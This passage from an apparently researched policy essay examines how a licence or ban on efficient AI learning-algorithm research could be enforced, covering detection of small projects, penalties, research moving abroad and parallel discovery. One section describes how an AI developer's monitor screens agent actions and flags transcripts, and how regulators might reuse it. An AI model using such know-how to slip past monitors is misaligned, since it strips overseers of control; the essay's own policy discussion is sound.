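| People with basic AI skills | 8 million, perhaps tens of millions | Users of Hugging Face in April 2025 | 73,000 or more |

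A large country could interview everyone in the first two groups, and several countries working together could do it more easily. Interviewing everyone with basic AI skills would take an agency the size of a small army, and nearly all of those interviewed would have nothing to report. The two shorter lists also consist of people who work on today's methods, so a neuroscientist who discovered how the brain learns might not appear on either.

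### Small projects

The agency's choice of list depends on how many people and chips the dangerous research requires. If it requires hundreds of experts and thousands of chips, the agency can concentrate on the list of 5,000 and on data centres. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would most likely notice a secret project of that size, but they concede that work on a different kind of AI "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware". In his talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described its methods as, to some extent, a "kitchen sink approach".

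In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) used the original papers to estimate what hardware the inventors of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

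The estimate leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the inventors used more compute than their papers show. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have found ways to use less. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, total compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that by 2028 the typical innovation will involve around 1,000 H100s. If that trend continues, and if the benefits of the most important advances appear only at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, research will become easier to detect. A ban might reverse the trend by pushing researchers towards ideas they can test with little compute.

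Electricity use makes large data centres easier to detect than small groups of chips. An H100 draws about as much power as an average home, according to Scher, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town, while eight use as much as a small block of flats.

A case from biology shows that a private facility can operate unnoticed. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, saw a garden hose coming out of the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found workers in lab coats, about a thousand mice, and refrigerators full of samples, some labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens. The company sold medical tests and had no licence to operate in California. Prosecutors later charged the man who ran it with distributing misbranded tests and lying to the Food and Drug Administration.

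Harper found the laboratory, which no biosecurity agency had found, because it broke ordinary building rules that she had the right to enforce. An office with eight chips needs no animals, refrigerators or plumbing, so a local inspector would have much less to notice.

Unlicensed research would therefore be easier to detect through informants than by looking for buildings. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A three-person start-up could not pay a large fine, so the government would have to fund the reward. Informants could include the three founders and their former colleagues, investors and suppliers.

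If a tip pointed to a site abroad, Article X of the MIRI draft would allow a "challenge inspection" with access within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states demand inspections that the host cannot refuse, though no state has used this right.

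### When AI agents do the research

All these headcounts are based on the assumption that people do the research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That is six times the estimated number of technical staff at all the leading companies, although an agent does not do the work of a full-time researcher.

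Anthropic measured this itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to assess AI's work carries risks. It also said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area it measured. METR's later assessment broadly supports this account, finding that people remained in control but that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration.

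AI agents that can do research make a ban harder to enforce because anyone with the model and enough chips can run more copies, and officials can't track those copies through conference attendance or job changes, as they could with human researchers. Officials would have to monitor what the world's chips were being used for instead of what a few thousand people were doing. However, Scher points out that close surveillance of software raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

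Anthropic already uses a monitor to examine every action its AI agents propose before they carry it out. In August the monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, but a regulator could require a similar one to look for restricted research. It would work only on computers whose owners had installed it, and it would have to recognise important new algorithms, which human experts find difficult.

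Suppose the start-up's agents test learning rules and find the tenfold improvement while the three researchers are asleep. An agent cannot go to prison or pay a fine, so a person or company would have to hold the licence and answer for what the agent did. The law could make the licence holder pay for any breach, even if no one was careless, and reserve prison for people who ordered the prohibited work or ignored an alert. It could also require software that stops an experiment when the gain passes the licensed limit.

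A company that supplies an AI agent could share responsibility for enforcement. It might have to check that a customer has a research licence before its model helps with new learning algorithms, as a pharmacist checks a prescription. A start-up would then have to reveal its best idea to a supplier that is probably also a competitor.

### Penalties and accidental discoveries

Scher and colleagues say that the penalties Article IX requires may need to be severe, and suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity.

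In the simplest model of deterrence, the expected penalty is the probability of catching a violator multiplied by the length of the sentence. A 1% chance of 20 years in prison and a 20% chance of one year both come to 0.2 years, but the second would probably deter more people. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. A government that can rarely detect small projects therefore cannot compensate just by threatening longer sentences.

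Scher speculates that a criminal ban would cut the total effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level. This estimate seems reasonable for companies, whose investors and staff have a lot to lose. It is less convincing for a founder who expects to become a billionaire, or for a secret government project whose staff have official protection.

AI could also make up for some of the missing people. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If that were true of research in general, a tenth of the researchers could do more than all of them did before. But the figure comes partly from informal polls, and METR estimates from test scores that Anthropic's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.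 People working illegally would also lack the company's models and data centres.

Severe penalties could discourage people from reporting accidental discoveries. Suppose a neuroscientist finds a restricted learning rule by chance. If she hides it, her expected penalty is p × S, where p is the probability that she is convicted and S is the severity of the penalty. If she reports it, prosecutors may not believe that it was an accident, so she still faces a probability q of conviction. She also faces other losses, c, such as losing the right to use the discovery. Reporting is the safer choice for her only if (p − q) × S is greater than c.

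If a researcher has a 5% chance of getting caught when she hides a discovery and a 10% chance of being convicted when she reports it, a 20-year sentence gives her an expected penalty of one year for hiding it and two years for reporting it. Doubling the sentence would double the difference. She would have a reason to report only if reporting were less likely to lead to punishment than hiding, and the easiest way to achieve that is to promise immunity to anyone who reports promptly and honestly. Article IX contains no such promise, and it is unclear whether Article X's whistleblower protections would cover someone who reports her own work.

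Immunity might tempt deliberate violators to claim they made their discovery by accident. Preregistered research plans and secure laboratory logs would help officials check such claims and would give honest researchers evidence in their favour. The government could also reduce c by paying for the discovery or giving the researcher confidential credit for it.

Under the MIRI draft, the national agency also has a reason to hesitate. It must share reports of accidental discoveries with the Research Controls division of the treaty's technical body, and Article X requires that body to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. If the neuroscientist worked in California and reported her learning rule, American officials would have to let the Chinese government see it too.

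## Whether restricted research moves abroad

If one government restricts research on learning algorithms and others do not, some of the work it stops will probably continue abroad. The share that does is called leakage. Even if the government's licensing agency found every unlicensed project in its own country, it would have little power over laboratories elsewhere.

Suppose a country does 40% of the world's research on learning algorithms, and a new law cuts that research by 80%. The law stops 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, of the world total. If half of the stopped research is done abroad instead, leakage is 50% and world research falls by only 16%. Leakage could even exceed 100% if foreign governments saw an opportunity and funded more research than the law had stopped.

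Research can move in several ways. Scientists can emigrate. A company can keep its staff at home and open a laboratory abroad, or a foreign collaborator can do the forbidden part of a project. Investors can also fund foreign teams, which moves the work without any scientists relocating.

### American stem cell research after 2001

The best-studied case is research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists first isolated them in 1998, by a method that destroyed embryos. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Work on new lines remained legal with private or state money, but scientists who also had federal grants had to do it in separate laboratories.

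Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect through citations. They took 16 important papers on these cells from a government review published just before the policy, and counted how often American and foreign scientists cited them each year. As a control they used 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. That field emerged at the same time, but the policy did not affect it. A general decline in American biology relative to the rest of the world would have appeared in both fields.

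American follow-on research was about 59% lower in 2002 and 2003, and 29% lower from 2004 to 2007, compared with foreign work and allowing for the trend in the control field. By 2007, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Follow-on research by scientists at the 25 leading universities recovered almost completely after 2003, probably because their universities could raise private money. Harvard's stem cell institute, founded in 2004, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers by purely American teams declined most. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

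These figures do not measure leakage directly. A project that moved from Boston to Singapore would widen the gap both by reducing American output and by adding to foreign output. The decline also began in 2001, too early for a policy announced that August to explain most of it. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged researchers.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted publications instead and found no significant American loss over the decade. Scientists in the United States contributed to 34% of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, the same share as for RNA interference. The two studies can be reconciled because only 42 of the stem cell papers appeared in the field's first five years, so even a severe early decline would hardly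 change the total for the decade.

Foreign collaboration helped make up the loss. Almost 30% of the American papers had a co-author abroad. From 2002 to 2010, American stem cell scientists worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the control fields. Vakili and colleagues also cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people said that American reluctance had given their countries a real chance in the field.

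Countries that restricted the research itself, and not just its funding, fared worse. Ten of them, including Germany, Japan and France, produced 25% of the papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on embryonic stem cells. Permissive countries produced 37% of the RNA interference papers and 54% of the stem cell papers. These shares cannot show whether the work missing from the restrictive countries moved abroad or never took place, because other countries' combined share would rise in either case.

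### Whether the scientists left

The policy raised fears that scientists would move abroad, especially after Roger Pedersen, a well-known stem cell scientist in San Francisco, left for Britain in 2001. For *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, Levine (2006) surveyed scientists about their plans, receiving 365 usable replies from stem cell researchers in late 2005 and 1,029 from biomedical researchers in less controversial fields a few months later. About 34% of the stem cell laboratory heads thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% in the other fields. Those in states that restricted the research were more inclined to leave than those in other states.

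Stem cell laboratory heads were 5.3 times as likely as their counterparts to have received a foreign job offer in the previous year, according to an article by Levine quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). This figure doesn't show how many moved. About two-thirds of the stem cell scientists also did not answer the survey, and those thinking of leaving may have been more likely to reply.

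Addresses on published papers show that moves abroad rose briefly in 2003 and then fell back, but the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. Many scientists chose California instead. Its voters had approved $3 billion for stem cell research in November 2004, and 34% of the job offers in Levine's survey were for positions there, compared with 11% in other fields. Of the embryonic stem cell researchers outside California who changed cities, about 5% moved there in 2003 and 12% in 2006.

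State money came too late to start the recovery in American output, which began in 2004. New Jersey awarded the first state grants, worth $5 million, in December 2005, and lawsuits delayed California's until April 2006. The money probably helped sustain the recovery, since by 2007 the states were providing $250 million a year and publications were growing much faster in the states that had funded the research early.

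Much of the stem cell work therefore moved to other funders within the United States. A research licence for AI would prevent such a move if it also applied to private work. More of the restricted research might then go abroad than in the stem cell case, but more of it might also end, as some of the German and Japanese work may have done.

### Encryption made outside the United States

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so American companies often sold weakened versions abroad. This gave foreign customers a good reason to buy from suppliers in other countries. The keys in the weakened versions were so short that a graduate student cracked one in three and a half hours in 1997.

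*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that development outside the United States was continuing and spreading to more countries. It counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016), which repeated the count long after the government had relaxed the controls. The later survey found 546 foreign products out of 865, as summarised in *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey*. The two surveys may have counted products differently, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that the foreign industry had shrunk.

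American companies moved some of the work abroad. In 1999 RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, opened an Australian subsidiary with two local programmers who had written a popular free encryption library. Because Australians developed the software in Australia, the company could sell it outside the United States without an American export licence. It had to move only the project and the money, since the programmers already lived there.

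The U.S. Department of Commerce still defended the remaining controls in 2001. It argued that foreign growth was concentrated in friendly countries and that a core group of leading companies supplied much of the world's encryption. The number of foreign products cannot settle the matter, because it does not measure their quality or sales, or how many would have existed without the controls. The controls also gave foreign companies customers, which a ban on research would do only indirectly.

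### A treatment divided between New York and Mexico

Mitochondria are small structures that supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. To prevent inherited mitochondrial disease, doctors can move the nuclear DNA from a mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. In late 2015 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications to try this in patients.

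John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, used the technique for a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to such a disease. His team created the embryo in New York and sent it to Mexico, where doctors transferred it to the mother. A boy was born in April 2016. Zhang told *New Scientist* that Mexico had "no rules". The FDA told him in a 2017 letter to stop marketing the technique, but it appears to have taken no further action.

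Only one step of the project had to leave the United States, and the specialists kept their New York clinic. Britain's Parliament, by contrast, voted in 2015 to allow the treatment under licence, and the HFEA licensed the first clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017. In 2025, doctors there reported eight births. They had also followed the children's health, which is difficult after a single procedure abroad. Licensing can therefore keep research in a country, or even attract it, if applicants have a realistic chance of getting a licence.

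### Where AI researchers go

The think tank MacroPolo tracked where researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference had studied and where they worked. Among the top fifth of researchers, 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. The American lead had narrowed since 2019, when 59% worked in the United States and 11% in China.

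Most leading Chinese researchers who had already settled in America seem to have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, and found 87 of them still at American institutions in 2025. China's gain in researchers probably owes more to people who never left than to emigrants returning. The Carnegie count leaves out people who publish nothing, and this omission matters more as companies keep their methods secret.

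A strict research law could change this pattern, because it would give people a new reason to leave, and many researchers have contacts and a right to work in another country. The three researchers at the start-up would not need to emigrate. They could send their learning rule to a friend in a permissive country, or rent a chip there over the internet and run the experiment from home.

### Rules for foreign researchers and travellers

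The United States already uses export law to try to stop people from taking controlled knowledge abroad. Under its "deemed export" rule, an employer who shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's country, and needs a licence if an actual export there would require one. Published research is exempt, so the rule would have little effect on learning algorithms unless the government first restricted their publication.

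In 2009 a judge sentenced J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison under a similar rule for military technology. Roth had let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with restricted data from an Air Force drone project. The case shows that the government can enforce such rules at a university, at least when a contract identifies the data as restricted. Nobody would label a new algorithm as restricted until somebody recognised its importance.

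Britain checks many foreign researchers before they arrive. Since 2007 its Academic Technology Approval Scheme has required students from most countries to get a certificate before starting postgraduate work in sensitive subjects, which now include AI. Citizens of the EU, the United States and several other allies are exempt. Britain extended the scheme to visiting researchers in 2021. Officials reportedly refused 1,104 Chinese applicants in 2022, compared with 13 in 2016. Part of the increase is due to the scheme's wider scope. The figures do not show how many of those refused went on to study the same subject elsewhere.

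Shutting out foreign scientists can also cause the leaks a government fears. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California whom officials suspected of communism. They held him for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led its missile programme. A licensing authority that removed Chinese researchers from American AI laboratories could send home people who already knew the restricted methods.

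China has reportedly tried to keep its AI specialists from leaving. According to news reports in 2025, officials advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, and some employees of the AI company DeepSeek handed in their passports. In 2026 the authorities reportedly stopped two founders of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China while they reviewed the company's sale to Meta. Travel limits may keep researchers in the country, but they cannot stop files from being sent abroad. Liberal democracies would also find it hard to hold the passports of people accused of no offence.

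### Reaching people and projects abroad

A government can instead apply its law to its citizens abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires member states to apply their criminal laws against chemical weapons to their nationals anywhere in the world. In October 2022, the United States began requiring Americans to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain advanced chips in China. American equipment companies withdrew staff from Chinese factories within days. The rule worked quickly because it affected large companies and well-paid specialists who wanted to keep their ties to the United States. A researcher who no longer planned to return would have less reason to obey.

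After Germany restricted research on embryonic stem cells in 2002, German scientists feared prosecution for contributing to foreign projects that used cell lines forbidden at home. In 2008 parliament limited the penalties to work done in Germany. This made collaboration legally safer, but it also allowed German scientists to help with research abroad that would have been a crime in Germany.

An international agreement could close this gap among its members. Article VIII of the MIRI draft would forbid governments from funding, hosting or facilitating banned research, so splitting a project between two member states would not make it legal. If Mexico and the United States had both accepted such a rule for mitochondrial replacement, Zhang could not have avoided it by sending an embryo across the border. A country outside the agreement could still host the banned step.

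Scher and colleagues would put pressure on countries that stayed outside their proposed agreement. They mention sanctions, visa bans and export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Chip controls have slowed some Chinese companies, but have also given them a reason to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. Chip controls are therefore a poor way to prevent research into efficiency, especially research that needs only a few chips.

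### Whether acting alone gives away the lead

Opponents of national licensing argue that it would give the lead to less careful states. The opening example gives a rough sense of this argument's strength. Suppose that every unit of research is equally likely to produce a breakthrough, and that without the law a breakthrough would take two years on average.

| | World research | Chance the breakthrough happens abroad | Average wait |
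|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 100% | 60% | 2.0 years |
| Law, no leakage | 68% | 88% | 2.9 years |
| Law, 50% leakage | 84% | 90% | 2.4 years |
| Law, 100% leakage | 100% | 92% | 2.0 years |

The amount of research that moves abroad strongly affects how long the law delays the discovery, but hardly changes who is likely to make it. A country that cuts its own research by 80% gives up most of its chance of being first even if nobody moves abroad. That loss is a serious objection for people who mainly fear that a hostile government will control AGI. It matters less to those who expect ASI to be equally dangerous whoever builds it, because they care mostly about the delay. A licence that let most domestic research continue under supervision would preserve more of the country's lead but shorten the delay.

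Scher and colleagues accept much of the objection, which is why they want the United States and China to act together. They estimate that even after a joint halt, the next closest competitor would catch up in a couple of years unless the two countries enforced the halt globally. According to MacroPolo, the two countries employed 70% of the top researchers in 2022. If both cut their research by 80%, other countries would have to almost double their own research to absorb half of the stopped work, which would equal 28% of the world total. A smaller share of the stopped work would therefore probably move abroad than under a law in one country, at least at first.

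Supporters of acting alone reply that other countries may copy a good rule. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research began as a committee's proposal in 1984, and at least a dozen countries have since put it into law. A country that goes first can show that a rule is workable and ask others to adopt it without seeming to seek an advantage.

### Human cloning as a test

Human cloning gives this hope some support. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned using cloning to produce babies, and several European countries signed a binding agreement against it. The United States has never passed a federal ban, though some states have. A few doctors and a religious group claimed to have cloned people, but nobody has confirmed a case. The norm against human cloning seems to have held despite large gaps in the law.

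The norm against cloning people was easy to accept. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, so trying the method on people would clearly have been dangerous. Few parents wanted a clone, and a country that refused to clone people gave up no industry or weapon. Researchers could also get the credit they wanted by cloning animals.

Cloning human embryos for research promised new treatments, and governments could not agree on whether to ban it. The United Nations began negotiating a ban on cloning babies in 2001, but the United States and others insisted that it also cover research. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration against all human cloning, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Britain, which had already licensed the cloning of embryos for research, voted against it, as did China. In 2013 a team in Oregon used private money to produce the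 first stem cells from cloned human embryos.

Research on efficient learning algorithms is more like research cloning than the cloning of babies, because many governments and companies want its results. It also offers them far more money and military power than cloned embryos did. A ban on building ASI might spread, as the ban on cloning babies did, if enough governments came to see ASI as a danger to themselves. But under a ban on making AI cheaper to train, each government would have to give up something useful that a neighbour might keep.

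## Whether parallel discovery defeats licensing

Restricted research can reappear even if no scientist, company or money moves abroad, because somebody outside the restrictions may have the same idea independently. Critics of research bans often conclude that they are futile. Their argument has four steps:

1. An idea becomes discoverable once its ingredients exist, such as earlier findings, suitable tools and a reason to want the result.
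2. Several groups will then reach it within a short time.
3. A licence stops some groups from searching but leaves the ingredients in place.
4. Licensing therefore changes who makes the discovery but hardly changes when it happens.

If this is right, stopping the three researchers at the start-up would only delay their learning rule a little, until another team published it. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has similarly justified joining the race to build ASI by saying that it would happen even without him.

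A licensing law would stop many groups at once, whereas one company stopping alone may change very little. If twenty groups are searching and one gives up, nineteen remain, but if sixteen give up, the search could take much longer, depending on how close the other four are to succeeding.

### Where the argument comes from

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) is the best-known early collection of cases. It lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) quotes its example of six men who each claimed to have applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

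In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further and argued that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that seem to have had only one discoverer, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about his work. Part of his evidence was that scientists hurry to publish because they expect somebody else to do so first. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarises Merton as seeing single discoveries as "merely forestalled multiples", meaning that others would have made them later. This is hard to test, because once a scientist has published an idea, nobody can observe how long the others would have taken to find it.

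Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Critics of licensing tend to leave out this condition. Licensing can reduce the attention investigators give to a problem, even though it cannot remove the accumulated knowledge.

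The legal scholar Mark Lemley applied the idea to patents in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), arguing that almost every significant new technology was developed by two or more teams at nearly the same time. Inventors respond to the same demand, and cheaper components make the same products practical for all of them. They also build on the same earlier steps, and only certain solutions are physically possible. Much of this applies to learning algorithms, since every AI company wants cheaper training and most researchers read the same papers.

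Lemley says that the few inventions with a single inventor often came from an accident or an experimental mistake, so stopping the right group could occasionally delay a discovery for a long time. But he also describes how James Watt's broad patent pushed rivals towards other steam engine designs, one of which made steam engines practical. A ban on one kind of learning algorithm might likewise lead researchers to a better one.

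### How often and how soon

A list of multiple discoveries leaves out ideas that only one person found, and nobody can list the ideas that everyone missed. Suppose each discoverable idea has one independent discoverer on average, and chance determines the actual number. About 37% of the ideas would have no discoverer, 37% would have one, and 26% would have two or more. A historian could therefore find many examples of multiple discovery even if most ideas were not discovered more than once.

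This pattern is called a Poisson distribution, and Merton's followers used it to model multiple discoveries. Li, Lin and Wu tested the model in *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), using a database of 40 million papers. They selected 12,564 influential papers that had largely displaced an earlier work in later citations, and treated those that displaced the same earlier work as a multiple discovery. For example, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church reformulated the same results by Kurt Gödel in different ways. The counts did not fit the Poisson model, because a few ideas had far more discoverers than it predicts.

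Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, but that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when they happen. Their method identifies papers that solved the same problem, whether or not their solutions matched. This may be the right standard for licensing, because a regulator would worry about any algorithm that could train AGI on a few chips.

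Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives rates instead of examples. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. Clancy estimates from the same survey that the chance of this on any one project was only about 2.5%. In structural biology, where scientists submit almost every new protein structure to one database, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Disputes at the US Patent Office over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of successful applications.

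If a scientist drops an idea and somebody else has a 2 to 3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody will publish it within 20 years. Clancy points out that important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. At 10% a year, his example rate for an important idea, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years falls to 12%. He concludes that science has a lot of redundancy for ideas that people can see will matter, but much less for those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

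Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* found more redundancy among major inventions. Of about 190 from 1800 to 1970, 105 had more than one serious attempt or workable description, and 72 had more than one success or near-success. The list includes some inventions whose importance people recognised only later, which is weak evidence against Clancy's conclusion. However, the essay counts attempts made many years apart. When Bell Labs tried to patent the transistor in 1948, for instance, Julius Lilienfeld had already filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, though he probably never built one.

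Several people can invent the same thing independently and still do so long after it became possible. (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter on the maser, a forerunner of the laser, whose ingredients had existed for decades before the American physicist Charles Townes combined them. Two Soviet physicists, Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, had the same idea at about the same time. Similarly, Henry Cavendish worked out what is now called Ohm's law in 1781 but did not publish it, and Georg Ohm published his own version in 1827.

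A highly efficient learning algorithm could belong to either of Clancy's groups. Many people are looking for one because companies would pay billions for it. But the crucial insight might first appear in a neuroscience paper that nobody connects with AI, in which case very few people would be working on it.

### Two secrets in cryptography

Secret discoveries give better evidence of delay because historians can compare the dates of the secret and public discoveries. At GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, James Ellis argued in January 1970 for the possibility of public-key cryptography, which needs no key agreed in advance. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

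In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method like Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in 1977 with RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. The public researchers were about six years behind Ellis, four behind Cocks and two behind Williamson. GCHQ did not officially disclose its work until 1997, according to a US government profile, *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that the agency has since published two of Ellis's papers from 1970. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* says Diffie accepted that the British had made the same invention in parallel.

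The second group of discoverers also saw more uses for the idea. Schneier writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British did not see it as a way to manage keys and never thought of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Someone who rediscovers a restricted learning algorithm might do more with it than the people who discovered it first and had to keep it secret.

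The other secret lasted longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. By 1974 its team knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. In this attack, a codebreaker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and uses the differences in the results to work out the key. The designers made the cipher resistant to the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had known about it.

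The secret held for about sixteen years even though the cipher was public, many academics studied it, and its unexplained resistance to the attack was a clue. In both cases outsiders were free to look for the method, so the delays show how long a small, unrestricted research community took to find it. A licence that also restricted outsiders would presumably have made the delays longer. But AI has far more researchers today than academic cryptography had in the 1970s.

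### Graphite and the Nth Country Experiment

Mark and Scher quote an official history suggesting that Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in the United States, may have been the first to withhold a nuclear paper, in February 1940. The graphite measurement that scientists kept secret that year was probably the most important withheld result.

The mistaken German measurement came from Walther Bothe's group in Heidelberg, which concluded in 1941 that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, probably because its samples were impure. Parallel research therefore gave the wrong answer, and seeing the correct American figure could have alerted the Germans to the mistake. The effect on the German programme is less certain. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, soon pointed to the impurities, and officials may have rejected graphite because purifying it was expensive. Germany also spent far less on the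 project than the United States did.

A halt in publication can also reveal secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. If well-known researchers on learning algorithms suddenly stopped publishing, competitors might draw a similar conclusion.

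The Nth Country Experiment tested what people could do once they knew something was possible. In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Two worked on it at a time. When they described an experiment they wanted to do, weapons experts told them the likely result. The physicists rejected the simplest kind of bomb as too easy and chose a plutonium implosion design. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

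The physicists produced only a design, and they knew from the start that implosion worked, which the wartime scientists had to discover. Researchers who want to match the brain's efficiency also already know that it is possible, and secrecy laws cannot take that knowledge away.

### Parallel discovery in AI

Backpropagation, one of the most important learning algorithms, was discovered independently by several people. It calculates how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can adjust that connection. Seppo Linnainmaa described the underlying method in 1970, and Paul Werbos developed a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published versions in 1985. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the algorithm widely known.

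Twelve years passed between Werbos's thesis and wide recognition, though nobody had restricted the method. Few people were studying neural networks, and computers were slow. Parallel discoveries can come much faster in a crowded field. In December 2013, two researchers in Amsterdam published the variational autoencoder, a kind of network that learns to generate data, and a team at DeepMind published essentially the same method within weeks.

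Reasoning models spread quickly as well. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which works through a long chain of reasoning before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model 69 days later, and Alibaba followed within about a week. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's release, DeepSeek published its R1 model with downloadable weights and a paper explaining the training method. DeepSeek reported results comparable to o1's on several mathematics and programming tests.

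These dates probably exaggerate how fast competitors would have made the discovery independently, because OpenAI had shown them that the approach worked and roughly what to try. It kept the algorithm and most of the model's reasoning secret, but said that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning. It also published a few complete examples of the reasoning, and charts showing that results improved with more training and with more time to think.

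Some of the ingredients were already public. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published a paper on mathematical reasoning that described the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. DeepSeek has denied deliberately copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though it acknowledged that the web text it used in training probably included some AI-generated material. The episode is good evidence that competitors can reproduce a method within months of seeing it succeed, but much weaker evidence about how soon they would have found it if OpenAI had said nothing.

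A more recent case concerns capability rather than a particular method. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored higher on one index at its release in July 2026 than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was then about eight months old. Within days, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. An algorithm that needed only a few chips would remove much of this obstacle for a group catching up.

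### A model of the delay

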